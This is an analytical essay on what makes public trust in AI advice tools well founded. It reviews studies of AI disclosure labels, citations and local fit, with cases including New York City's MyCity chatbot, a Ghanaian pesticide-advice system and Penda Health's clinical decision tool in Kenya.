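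Regular use predicted trust far better than age, education or politics did. People who used chatbots at least weekly had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting them that other respondents had, depending on the topic. Use may build trust, but people who already trust chatbots also have more reason to use them. The respondents came from an online research panel, and 93% had used a chatbot before, so the survey probably overstates how familiar the wider public is with them.

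A ranking of trusted sources doesn't predict which one people will consult. Enock and Margetts suggest that people may consult a source they trust less if they trust it enough and can reach it easily. The Kenyan farmer might well prefer an extension officer's advice but use the app because it is available that night.

### The price of disclosure and the price of concealment

If mentioning AI makes advice less credible, an organisation has an incentive not to mention it. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues tested what happens when a public health agency discloses its use of AI and when others find out later. In December 2024, they showed 1,500 American adults four social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. The posts covered antibiotics, strep throat, skin cancer and hearing loss.

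The posts were real ones from the CDC's Instagram account, and as far as the researchers knew, AI had played no part in them. Some participants saw a label saying that AI had generated or edited the posts, some saw a statement that AI was not involved, and some saw no mention of AI. A final group saw no label but afterwards read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for such posts and had decided not to disclose it.

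Labelling the posts as AI work lowered their credibility, which was high to begin with, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Posts labelled "edited by AI" were no more credible than those labelled "generated by AI", so people seem not to have given the agency credit for using AI less. Saying that AI was not involved had no clear benefit over saying nothing.

People who saw the AI label also did worse on questions about the posts' content. Their odds of answering correctly appear to have been 17% lower, though Long and colleagues describe them as knowing 17% less. Participants got about 79% of the questions right on average, so the drop in correct answers would be around three percentage points.

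People who learned about the AI only afterwards rated the CDC's trustworthiness half a point lower than those who had known from the start. They also considered the agency less transparent. Early disclosure avoided this damage, but it didn't clearly make the agency seem more transparent than saying nothing.

An agency that discloses its use of AI will lose a little trust with each message, while one that stays silent risks a larger loss if the truth comes out. Silence is tempting because participants generally didn't suspect AI when nobody mentioned it, but a journalist or an employee can reveal it years later, and distrust of the agency could then affect everything it publishes. The experiment measured reactions within minutes and used uncontroversial topics, so the damage might fade over time, or be much greater if a message had harmed someone.

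Professionals also have to choose whether to disclose that they use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated doctors who mentioned using AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathic than doctors who didn't, even when the AI was used only for administration. Average willingness to book an appointment was 3.61 points when the doctor didn't mention AI, 3.32 when the doctor used it for administration, and 3.15 when it helped with treatment. Doctors who disclose even administrative use may therefore lose patients to those who use AI without saying so.

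If a system often gives wrong answers, a label that lowers its credibility could prevent harm by making people check them. With the CDC posts, the loss of credibility was a mistake, because the label gave no accurate information about their quality. None of these experiments tested whether disclosure helps people reject wrong advice, so they show how it affects trust but not whether it leads people to rely on advice appropriately.

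### Borrowed authority in New York City

A trusted institution can lend its credibility to a tool that doesn't deserve it. In September 2023, New York City launched a chatbot on MyCity, its official website for public services, to answer questions about running a business in the city. Business owners had good reason to trust the site on this subject, because the city makes and enforces many of the rules.

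Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested the chatbot in 2024. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that the chatbot's answers would have led businesses to break the law. They indicated that employers could take a cut of workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. Wilkins's *Fight City Hall* quotes another answer, "yes, you can make your store cashless in New York City", although a 2020 city law forbids cashless stores.

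The city kept the chatbot on its official site after the first reports of problems (Offenhartz, *New York City's AI chatbot*, 2024). Eric Adams, then the mayor, acknowledged the problems but said the chatbot needed real-world use to improve (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024). Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible" (quoted in NYU Tandon, *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*).

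The city added a warning not to treat the responses as legal or professional advice, and later required visitors to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it. But an owner asking about tips wanted something very like legal advice, and the city's name made the chatbot seem like the place to get it. The general warning also didn't show which answers were wrong, so an owner who took it seriously would have had to doubt the correct ones too.

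The problems persisted. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot gave different responses to identical questions. When asked about disposing of business waste, it first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer to the same question. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" or using unusual word order could also change the response. The auditors warned that this might particularly disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English.

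The city's technology office and the auditors also disagreed about how to measure the chatbot's accuracy. The office claimed it was above 95%, but the auditors objected that the office had left out some questions. When they included every question asked in August 2025, they calculated an accuracy between 84.8% and 92.7%.

The auditors and the office also disagreed about users' ratings. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions, but only 70 users gave a thumbs up or down, and 50 of those ratings were negative. The auditors reported that 71% of users who gave a rating were dissatisfied. The office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, which counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. True satisfaction is unknown, since people with a complaint may be more likely to leave a rating.

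These figures don't measure how many owners believed the chatbot or acted on its advice. The case is evidence that a government can keep its name on a faulty tool for more than two years, but it doesn't establish how much harm that did. The city took the chatbot down by early February 2026, after Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and named cutting it as a way to save money.

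In October 2026, Mamdani's administration proposed a rule that would require businesses with automated customer service to disclose their chatbots, avoid repeatedly giving customers irrelevant or incorrect information, and let customers talk to a person instead (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). Disclosure alone would have done little to help MyCity's users, who already knew they were using a chatbot. Talking to a person who knew the law on tips could have helped them more.

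## Do cited sources make trust better founded?

Unlike an institution's name, a cited source gives people a way to check the advice themselves. Suppose the farmer's app recommends a product and a dose, and cites page 12 of the ministry's list of permitted pesticides. The model may have invented the list. The list may be real but give a different dose on page 12. Or page 12 may give that dose, but in an old edition printed before the ministry banned the product.

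Opening a link is usually enough to show that a cited source exists. To find out whether the source supports the claim, a reader has to read the passage, and to judge whether the source is sound, they have to know who wrote it, when and why. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) makes invented sources less likely, but someone still has to make the other two checks.

People can't tell a good citation from a bad one by how it looks on the screen. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) examined 1,517 references in nine AI chat systems and found that current designs often reduce them to "static decorations" instead of helping people check.

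### How much citations raise trust

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers to nine search queries, such as how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control reduces crime. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with its search results. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

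Everyone read the same text. The researchers varied only what came with it: a label, references, coloured highlighting, or a figure for how many other users had found such answers helpful.

| Comparison | Difference in trust |
|---|---|
| Labelled as AI, compared with ordinary search | −0.043 |
| With references, compared with none | +0.091 |
| One invalid reference, compared with all valid | −0.021 |
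| With highlighting, compared with none | −0.157 |
| Only low-confidence highlighting, compared with both kinds | −0.338 |
| Low helpfulness figure, compared with a high one | −0.213 |

The AI label made very little difference to trust, and the effect was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that reshuffled the group assignments (p = 0.27). But the label lowered people's willingness to share an answer with a friend by 0.141 points.

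References passed the stricter test (p = 0.03), but their effect was also small, at about 1.5% of the scale's full range. They clearly raised trust on only three of the nine topics: inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs lost to AI. They had no clear effect for vaccines or healthcare. Łajewska and Balog (2026) found in *Trust Me on This* that citing sources raised trust for factual and technical questions, but that people largely ignored the sources for subjective ones. The vaccine result doesn't fit neatly with this, since how often adults need vaccines is a factual question.

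More worryingly, an invalid reference raised trust about as much as a valid one. The researchers replaced one link with a broken one in five of the answers, and with a working but irrelevant one in two others. Neither change made a detectable difference to trust. However, the other links in each answer were still good, and people could only find the bad one by opening it. Participants who saw references clicked about one extra time for every three answers, so most probably never found it. The experiment shows that people overlook a single bad link, but not whether they would trust an answer if they knew its sources were fake.

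Google's original answers also contained bad citations. The answer about fighting inflation included measures for fighting deflation and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Li and Aral excluded that answer from the comparison of valid and invalid references because it had no valid version.

### Highlighting and other people's ratings

Li and Aral conclude that showing an AI system's confidence lowers trust whether that confidence is high or low. Their experiment marked statements green if Google had supposedly found similar content elsewhere, and orange if it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange, but none had only green, so the experiment didn't test the effect of high confidence by itself.

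Most of the lost trust seems to have come from answers highlighted only in orange. They were trusted 0.338 points less than answers with both colours, while highlighting as a whole lowered trust by 0.157 points. If about half the highlighted answers had only orange, highlighting in both colours barely changed trust.

Some loss of trust was also justified. The researchers had highlighted claims in orange after confirming that other web pages contradicted them, so a careful reader should have become more doubtful. Ideally, readers would doubt the orange sentences and keep trusting the green ones. Participants rated only whole answers, so the study doesn't show whether they did this.

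People may also misunderstand what a confidence label means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

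The helpfulness figures had a larger effect than the references. The researchers gave some answers a random figure between 65% and 95%, and others one between 5% and 35%. Li and Aral report that high figures raised trust and low ones reduced it. This change in trust was unfounded, because the figures had nothing to do with the quality of the answers. A pesticide app that displayed its users' ratings could have the same effect, especially if farmers rated the advice before they knew how their crops had turned out.

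### Does checking lower trust, or does doubt prompt checking?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations relevant to the answer, while others saw citations drawn at random from earlier participants' questions.

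Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, while random ones left it only about 0.13 points higher than no citations, so people responded to relevance. The statistical tests treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

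ChatGPT wrote each answer first, and a search engine then found pages that matched it, so even the relevant citations were not the sources of the answers. The pages existed and were on the right subject, but the researchers had not established that they supported the claims.

Participants could check a citation by hovering over it to see its web address. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. More than half of the people shown five citations checked at least once, compared with a quarter of those shown one.

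People who checked the citations tended to trust the answer less. Finding a poor source could have lowered their trust, or they could have checked because they already had doubts. Ding and colleagues favour the second explanation, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone involves not monitoring them. One result supporting this is that people who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less, which they might have done if finding a poor source had shaken their confidence.

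That still doesn't rule out an effect on trust in the answer participants had just checked. They rated each answer only once, so the data can't separate the doubt they began with from any doubt that checking added. An experiment could settle this by asking a random half of participants to open the source and recording everyone's trust before and after.

Appropriate reliance depends more on whether checking lowers trust in answers their sources don't support than on whether it lowers trust on average. If half the sources support their claims and half don't, good checking should raise trust in some answers and lower it in others, and the average might not change. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who verified sources became better at judging when to rely on an AI system, although they still accepted some wrong answers.

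Checking also helps less if people use the same sources as the assistant, because this can reveal that the assistant misread a page but not that the page is wrong. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026), 20 people used the AI assistant built into Microsoft's web browser. Citations made its answers seem more trustworthy, but participants didn't feel a need to check them. When they did check facts, they often turned to the same sources as the assistant.

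### Real sources that reviewers would reject

Before the Icelandic service on the European Union reopened for a 2026 referendum on resuming membership talks, Einarsson and colleagues tested whether its sources were sound. They used a language model to write 287 questions based on the public debate. The service answered each one twice, once from a curated archive and once by searching the open web.

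The archive contained about 670 articles written by experts and approved by editors between 2011 and 2013. For web searches, the model was instructed to prefer authoritative sources and avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites.

Five social science students, from bachelor's to doctoral level, produced 551 evaluations of 449 answers. All had a background in European affairs, and the study calls them experts. They judged each answer on seven criteria, including accuracy and whether it answered the question, and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

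The reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers (35%). Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthy sources and 23 for irrelevant ones. The most common objections were that a page came from a partisan outlet, was an opinion piece, or gave a second-hand account of information available in a primary source. Since the average web answer cited nearly six sources, the flags covered only about one citation in ten.

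For the archive, the reviewers flagged a source in 16 of 262 answers, or 6%. That figure isn't comparable with the 35%, because reviewers could flag archive articles only for being out of date. Most flags also reflect only one reviewer's opinion. Two reviewers independently flagged a source in the same answer only six times, so the study can't show how often they would have agreed.

Bad sources were hard to detect from the writing. Of the web answers with a flagged source, 90% answered the question, compared with 93% of the others, and 73% read well in Icelandic, compared with 83%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though a study of this size could miss a modest one. The reviewers did rate these answers lower overall, judging 47% publishable after minor edits, compared with 81% of the rest. But they had just inspected the sources, which a citizen reading the answer might never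 do.

Telling the model which sources to trust had little effect. In a separate test, the researchers ran the questions with and without a list of trusted websites in the model's instructions. With the list, 21% of citations went to websites on it, compared with 12% without. Unlisted websites could also be reliable, so these figures measure how closely the model followed the list, not the quality of its sources.

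In the main evaluation, the service never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In this test, it cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The two runs used the same model, questions and search tool, but they took place a few days apart and collected citations in different formats. An agency that checks its system's sources once may therefore need to check them again after a seemingly minor technical change.

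### Coverage or source quality

The archive had better-vetted sources, but the model often couldn't answer questions from them. Reviewers judged that answers based on the web addressed the question 91.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those based on the archive. In most of the archive failures, the model returned a message that it didn't have enough information. When it did answer from the archive, its answers were about as accurate as those from the web (89% and 85%), and reviewers were more likely to consider them publishable.

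At those rates, the archive would give about 43 accurate answers and 5 inaccurate ones to 100 questions, and leave 52 unanswered. The web would give about 78 accurate answers and 14 inaccurate ones, and leave 8 unanswered. The web's 35 extra accurate answers come with about 8 extra inaccurate ones, so the archive is better only if an inaccurate answer does over four times as much harm as an accurate one does good. That might be true of pesticide doses, but probably not of the history of Iceland's talks with the European Union.

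This calculation assigns no harm to an unanswered question, but the actual harm depends on what people do next. A farmer who gets no answer from the ministry's archive might call an extension officer, or she might ask a general chatbot that takes its answer from a pesticide seller's website.

An organisation can expand the archive an AI tool draws on without letting the tool search the whole web. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes AVA, a World Bank tool that answers policy questions from the bank's own reports and declines when they don't support an answer. When AVA had about 50 reports, it declined between 40% and 70% of questions. After the bank expanded the collection to more than 4,000 reports, the rate fell to about 10%, although the standard of evidence stayed the same.

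Someone also has to keep an archive up to date. The Icelandic articles dated from 2013 or earlier, and every flag on them was for being outdated.

### How professionals use page references

AVA links each claim to a page in a World Bank report and highlights the relevant passage. More than 2,200 people in 116 countries signed up to use it between May and August 2025, most of them from outside the bank. The researchers, who included World Bank staff, interviewed 20 of the people who signed up. Seventeen gave the citation feature the top rating for usefulness.

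These users checked selectively, opening a citation when a claim surprised them, seemed counterintuitive or contained a number. None reported finding a claim that its source didn't support. Many already knew and trusted the bank's reports, so they had less reason to doubt the sources.

Selective checking makes good use of limited time. Suppose AVA gave an analyst 100 claims, 10 of them wrong, and she had time to check 20. Checking at random would find about 2 errors. If 6 of the wrong claims looked surprising and she checked all the surprising claims first, she would find those 6 but miss the 4 that matched what she expected. Selective checking is therefore least likely to correct an expert's mistaken beliefs.

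The interviews can't show how accurate AVA's citations were, because 20 volunteers checking the claims that caught their attention could easily miss errors. Users who answered a short survey inside the tool were less enthusiastic than the interviewees, and 65 out of 100 found the citations relevant. Interviewees also described saving a lot of time, but when Karnatak and colleagues compared people randomly offered early access with people who had to wait, they found no significant difference in how much time AI saved them.

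Qayyum, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *SpheriCity*, asked six sustainability experts to rate a chatbot's answers about how cities manage materials and waste. The chatbot drew on 36 reports and gave page references. Its designers took the page numbers from the documents' records instead of having the model generate them, which makes invented references much less likely. Qayyum and colleagues acknowledge that the model can still misrepresent what is on the page.

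The experts needed traceable sources before they would trust an answer, however well written, because their work requires them to justify recommendations to others. But page references weren't enough to keep their trust when an answer contained an obvious mistake. The chatbot described Florida as a city and used Panama City in an answer about Southeast Asia, and the experts took such errors as signs that it might be misrepresenting the reports more generally.

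The experts could spot those mistakes because they knew the geography and the reports. The page numbers might have reassured a newcomer. The study also used answers the researchers had generated in advance, so it is better evidence of what experts say they want from citations than of how they would check them at work.

### When a citation works as evidence

A citation works as evidence when its quality affects what people believe. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports such a case. A chatbot made claims about a dataset, and its citations opened a small window showing the steps and results of the analysis behind each claim. Compared with no explanation, the citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims seem less accurate. For incorrect claims, they also worked better than showing the code, probably because the steps were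 easier to follow.

The window showed the evidence next to the claim, in a form people could understand. A model's own explanation of its answer can have the opposite effect. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that when people checked information that AI had extracted from documents, explanations written by a language model let them work quickly but made them less likely to notice errors.

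A citation doesn't make trust better founded if it would raise trust just as much when wrong. This applies to the bad links in Li and Aral's experiment and to most of the citations that Ding's participants never checked. More citations don't guarantee quality either. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found no significant relationship between how often six chatbots cited sources and how accurate they were, though a comparison of only six could easily miss a real relationship.

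Citations that are only for show may do more harm in local decisions than in experiments. Warren and colleagues tested source and confidence labels on 5,151 people. The labels had small effects on people's first impressions, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. A farmer or caseworker may never find out whether an answer was correct, so a false first impression could last.

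Some people can use a citation to check an AI's answer, while others can't. An extension officer who knows the ministry's list can open page 12, compare the dose and notice that the edition is old. The farmer may have only a small phone screen and a link to a long document in English. The app could help her by showing the relevant line in Kikuyu, with the product name and the list's date. She could then compare that line with the label on a bottle in the shop. She still couldn't tell whether the ministry had since changed the list, so whoever runs the app would have to check that for her.

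## Does fitting a system to local conditions win trust?

Local grounding means fitting a system's output to the rules, language, resources and conditions of the place where people use it. A system can fit some of these and not others. For example, an app that showed the farmer a line of the ministry's list in Kikuyu would fit Kenya's rules and her language, but not her budget. Users notice some kinds of fit much sooner than others.

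### Five kinds of local fit

Advice has to agree with local rules and facts. AI Consult is a language-model tool that checks clinicians' work at Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in and around Nairobi. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues interviewed staff about the tool's first version for *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (2026). One clinician said that its advice on fluids for dehydration and on diabetes drugs could differ from Kenya's national protocol.

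A system also has to understand local words and names. The same tool could mistake Zefcolin, a local brand of cough syrup, for an antibiotic.

The system must recommend options that people can get and afford. The farmer in Pethe's story received sound advice to buy a spray, but she couldn't afford it. Penda's clinicians described recommendations for drugs that aren't sold in Kenya and for tests that clinics like theirs rarely perform.

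Advice can suit the country and the budget but not the individual case. Suppose the ministry permits a spray, the shop stocks it and the farmer can afford it, but she plans to pick her maize in a week and the label requires a two-week wait before harvest. An app that doesn't account for her harvest date will wrongly recommend the spray, just as a risk score can leave out something a caseworker knows about a family.

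Finally, someone has to test the system's accuracy on local data. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested an American tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on data from 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The tool scored a patient with sepsis above one without it about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its developer had reported 76% to 83%. The tool missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

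Part of that gap may come from different definitions of sepsis rather than differences between hospitals. The tool is also several years old, so the result is weak evidence about current tools. Still, a nurse in Michigan could not have learned from any single alert that the tool worked worse there than its developer had reported.

A farmer hears at once whether a farming app speaks Kikuyu, and she learns the price of the spray it recommends when she reaches the shop. She can't tell whether anyone has tested the app on photographs from Kenyan fields. The kinds of fit that people notice most easily probably win the most trust, though a kind of fit they can't see may matter more to whether the app deserves it.

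### The fear of being treated as an average case

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge proposed that people resist medical AI partly because of "uniqueness neglect", the belief that a machine will overlook what is special about their case. In one experiment, the researchers offered about 200 business students a free stress assessment. Everyone read that the provider had been right in 82% to 85% of earlier cases. About 40% signed up when the provider was a doctor, and about 26% when it was a computer.

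In further experiments, the resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual. It disappeared when participants judged care for somebody else, when the description presented the AI's care as personalised, and when the AI only supported a doctor who made the decision.

Later work suggests that the fear of having one's individuality overlooked is not universal and explains only part of the resistance. In the comparison of Americans and Indians that Everett and colleagues describe, it lowered trust among the Americans. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found another source of resistance. People overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions, so an algorithm seems more mysterious by comparison.

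Involving a doctor doesn't always remove the resistance either. Reis and colleagues found that it persisted when advice was labeled as coming from a doctor and an AI together, perhaps because the label left unclear who would make the decision. Longoni's team had told participants that the doctor would decide.

Participants in the personalised care experiment read only a description, and a developer can write "tailored to you" on any app. Those words may ease the fear of being overlooked whether or not the app collects any information about the user.

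### How a Ghanaian system builds in local rules

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Pezego-HITL*, describe a system that does more than claim to be local. Farmers in Ghana use it to report crop damage and get advice on pests. The letters HITL stand for "human in the loop", meaning that a person checks the software's output. A farmer might report fall armyworm on maize near Ejura, in the Ashanti region. If the system has no suitable earlier answer, it works as follows:

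1. Software turns the report into a query to a database of pesticides, and retrieves the entries that match the pest, the crop and its stage of growth.
2. A language model drafts advice from those entries, under instructions to recommend no chemical that is missing from them.
3. A second set of instructions has the model check the draft. It looks for unregistered products, doses that don't suit the growth stage and local bans, and it sends a faulty draft back for rewriting.
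4. An extension officer responsible for the farmer's area approves the draft or edits it.
5. The system stores the approved answer for use with similar reports.

Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can fetch a passage about the right pesticide but the wrong crop, because the passage closely resembles the question. A database query can return only records that match both the pesticide and the crop.

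For each new report, the system calculates how closely it resembles a stored case:

score = 0.6 × match of location + 0.4 × similarity of the damage described

The system reuses a stored answer if the score is 0.83 or above. The score drops to zero if the crop, pest or growth stage differs. If the locations match perfectly, a damage similarity of (0.83 − 0.6) / 0.4, or 0.575, is enough. A report of light damage might therefore retrieve advice that an officer approved for a heavier attack.

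Whether an officer would notice depends on whether officers review reused answers, which the paper leaves unclear. Li and colleagues say that the system serves stored answers immediately, but also that officers validate all drafts. If reused answers skip review, a farmer could see her advice marked as approved by an officer when the officer had approved it for someone else's field.

To test the system, the researchers ran 1,240 simulated reports through it and four simpler versions. An answer counted as compliant only if it satisfied every rule. The usefulness score measured how much of the necessary practical detail an answer contained, such as the dose and safety instructions.

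| Version | Share of answers that complied with the rules | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| With ordinary document search | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| With a database query instead | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| With rule checks and rewriting | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Full system, including stored answers | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The researchers repeated the test with a weaker model that an agency could run on its own computers. The model complied with local rules in 44% of cases alone and 86% with the full system. The second figure was well above the stronger model's result alone, so adding the system improved compliance more than switching to the stronger model did.

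Another language model scored all the answers. In a separate check against officers' decisions, it flagged 16 of the 19 drafts that officers had substantially corrected and wrongly flagged two others, so its scores are useful but imperfect. An answer can also comply with the rules and still be wrong. For example, a permitted pesticide at a legal dose wastes money if the system has misidentified the pest.

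### What officers changed and what farmers said

Officers reviewed 135 real drafts during training sessions. They approved 102 as written, reworded 14 without changing the farming advice, and corrected the other 19. Of those 19 corrections, 16 involved the choice or dose of pesticide. For instance, officers added the brand names that local shops sell, or gave the dilution as 30 to 40 millilitres per knapsack sprayer. These small edits added local details that a national database is likely to lack. A farmer who knows only the name of an active ingredient may not know which bottle to buy.

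Li and colleagues treat an officer's approval as proof that a draft was correct. But nobody checked the approved drafts independently, and officers could have missed mistakes, especially while they were still learning the app. In a survey, 14 of the 30 officers agreed that they had noticed cases where the AI was wrong. Li and colleagues misreport this as mistakes "in nearly half of the cases", but the officers said only that they had seen some.

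The researchers also surveyed 36 farmers. Of these, 33 said they trusted the recommendations generated by the app, and 34 agreed that knowing an officer had checked their report made them trust the advice more. Li and colleagues conclude that officers' verification is the main source of the farmers' trust and that purely automated advice lacks the same credibility. The survey can't support that, because no group of farmers used the app without an officer.

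The people who built the system also ran the study. Three of the eight authors work for Mutus Tech, a Liverpool company, and the paper credits two of them with engineering work. This is a reason to want an outside test, but the officers' corrections are informative no matter who collected them.

Pezego also fit local conditions in one way but not another. Its advice followed Ghanaian pesticide rules, but farmers and officers asked for voice messages and for Twi, a major local language. The farmers who answered the survey still trusted the app, but the survey may have missed those who couldn't use it in its existing form.

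### Clinics in Kenya: more use without better fit

Penda Health's clinics show how local fit compares with other influences on the use of AI systems. Most patients there see clinical officers, who treat patients on their own after three years of training and a supervised internship.

In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians asked for feedback by pressing a button in the patient's electronic record. Obong'o and colleagues found that its use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months in 2024. The tool stayed the same apart from one new type of feedback added near the end, so better local fit can't explain the increase. Training, support from colleagues and growing familiarity are more likely causes. Some clinicians recalled fearing at first that the tool would replace them.

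Clinicians rated 31% of the tool's responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. But in interviews they described the missing drugs, the confusion over cough syrup and the departures from Kenyan protocol, and asked for closer alignment with national guidance. The ratings show general approval, but Penda could have learned little from them about what to fix. Many clinicians also skipped the tool when a case looked familiar, so it couldn't catch the mistakes they made confidently.

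Penda introduced a new version in January 2025. It runs in the background and checks the record each time a clinician finishes an important part of it. A green tick means it found no problem, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can still leave the decision unchanged. The instructions to the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, included a summary of practice guidelines and details of Penda's clinics. The developers also stopped it from recommending tests that the clinics didn't have.

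*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports on a study of almost 40,000 visits to 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly gave 57 clinicians access to the AI tool, while 49 worked without it. Outside doctors reviewed the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

After a trial month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. OpenAI funded the study, and its staff helped analyse the results and write the paper.

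### Getting clinicians to act on good advice

In the first month, clinicians with the tool often left red alerts unresolved. The software also generated alerts for the control group, but hid them so that the two groups could be compared. At the start, between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with a problem still marked red. Although the tool already had its local instructions, clinicians who could see the alerts acted much like those who couldn't.

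Penda found several practical causes. The tool had become slow, so its engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, too late for an alert to help, so managers coached them to write during the visit. An earlier design showed alerts only after the patient moved to another room. By then the clinician had often explained the treatment and found it awkward to change. The five senses of local fit above concern the content of the advice, but Penda also had to get the timing right.

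Penda also chose respected clinicians to coach their colleagues, discussed cases in which an alert had improved care, and told each clinician how they ranked on unresolved alerts. The share of visits that ended in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the control group. The reduction in treatment errors, which was 4% in the trial month and could have been chance, grew to 13%.

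Penda was also improving the software and its instructions in that first month, so the study can't show how much each change contributed. The drop in unresolved alerts also doesn't prove that trust had grown, because clinicians who know their managers are ranking them may act on an alert they doubt. All the clinicians with the tool who answered the survey said it improved their care, but only 36 of the 57 responded.

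The doctors' reviews also show how much clinicians should have relied on the colours. The table gives the share of visits in which reviewers found an error in a given part of the visit, grouped by the tool's last alert on that part.

| Last alert | Errors in diagnosis | Errors in treatment | Errors in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

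A red alert for diagnosis or treatment was a good reason to look again, but the colours were nearly useless for tests. Reviewers also found an error in a third of the visits that got a green tick for treatment. The exact percentages are uncertain because the reviewers' agreement with one another was only fair. Still, a clinician who had learned to respect the red alerts could easily have trusted the green ticks too much.

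### Better notes, but no clear change for patients

A later randomised trial ran in the same chain between April and July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Some of Penda's staff co-wrote the paper.

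The main outcome was treatment failure, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians didn't (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but that difference could be due to chance. They estimate an effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

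The trial was too small to be conclusive. Its sample size was based on the tool halving treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which few tools could do where most patients recover anyway. Two weeks is also too short to see whether better treatment of diabetes or high blood pressure prevents harm.

Clinicians with the tool wrote better records. The odds that expert reviewers found an appropriate diagnosis in the notes were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it, and the odds that they found an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. However, clinicians could copy parts of the tool's suggestions into the record, so the notes may have improved more than the care did. The same doubt applies to the earlier study, in which reviewers also judged the care from the notes.

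The trial gives unusually direct evidence on whether clinicians relied on the right advice. A panel of Kenyan family doctors examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the tool's advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those included all 195 cases in which clinicians fully followed the advice, the panel still found at least 521 of the other 805 responses unjustified.

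Many of the clinicians seem to have relied on the tool too little, even though their colleagues' ratings of the first version were almost all positive. The trial had added no incentives to use the tool. Some clinicians may have had unrecorded reasons for rejecting its advice, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test. If so, the panel judged the advice without the local knowledge that would have justified rejecting it.

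NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought had a cold. She then saw a yellow alert recommending a heart check because his heart rate was high, and she heard a sound that led a specialist to diagnose a heart defect. The tool had picked out something particular to this child, which people who fear uniqueness neglect expect a machine to miss. This is only one case, though, and it depended on a yellow alert, which clinicians can choose not to open.

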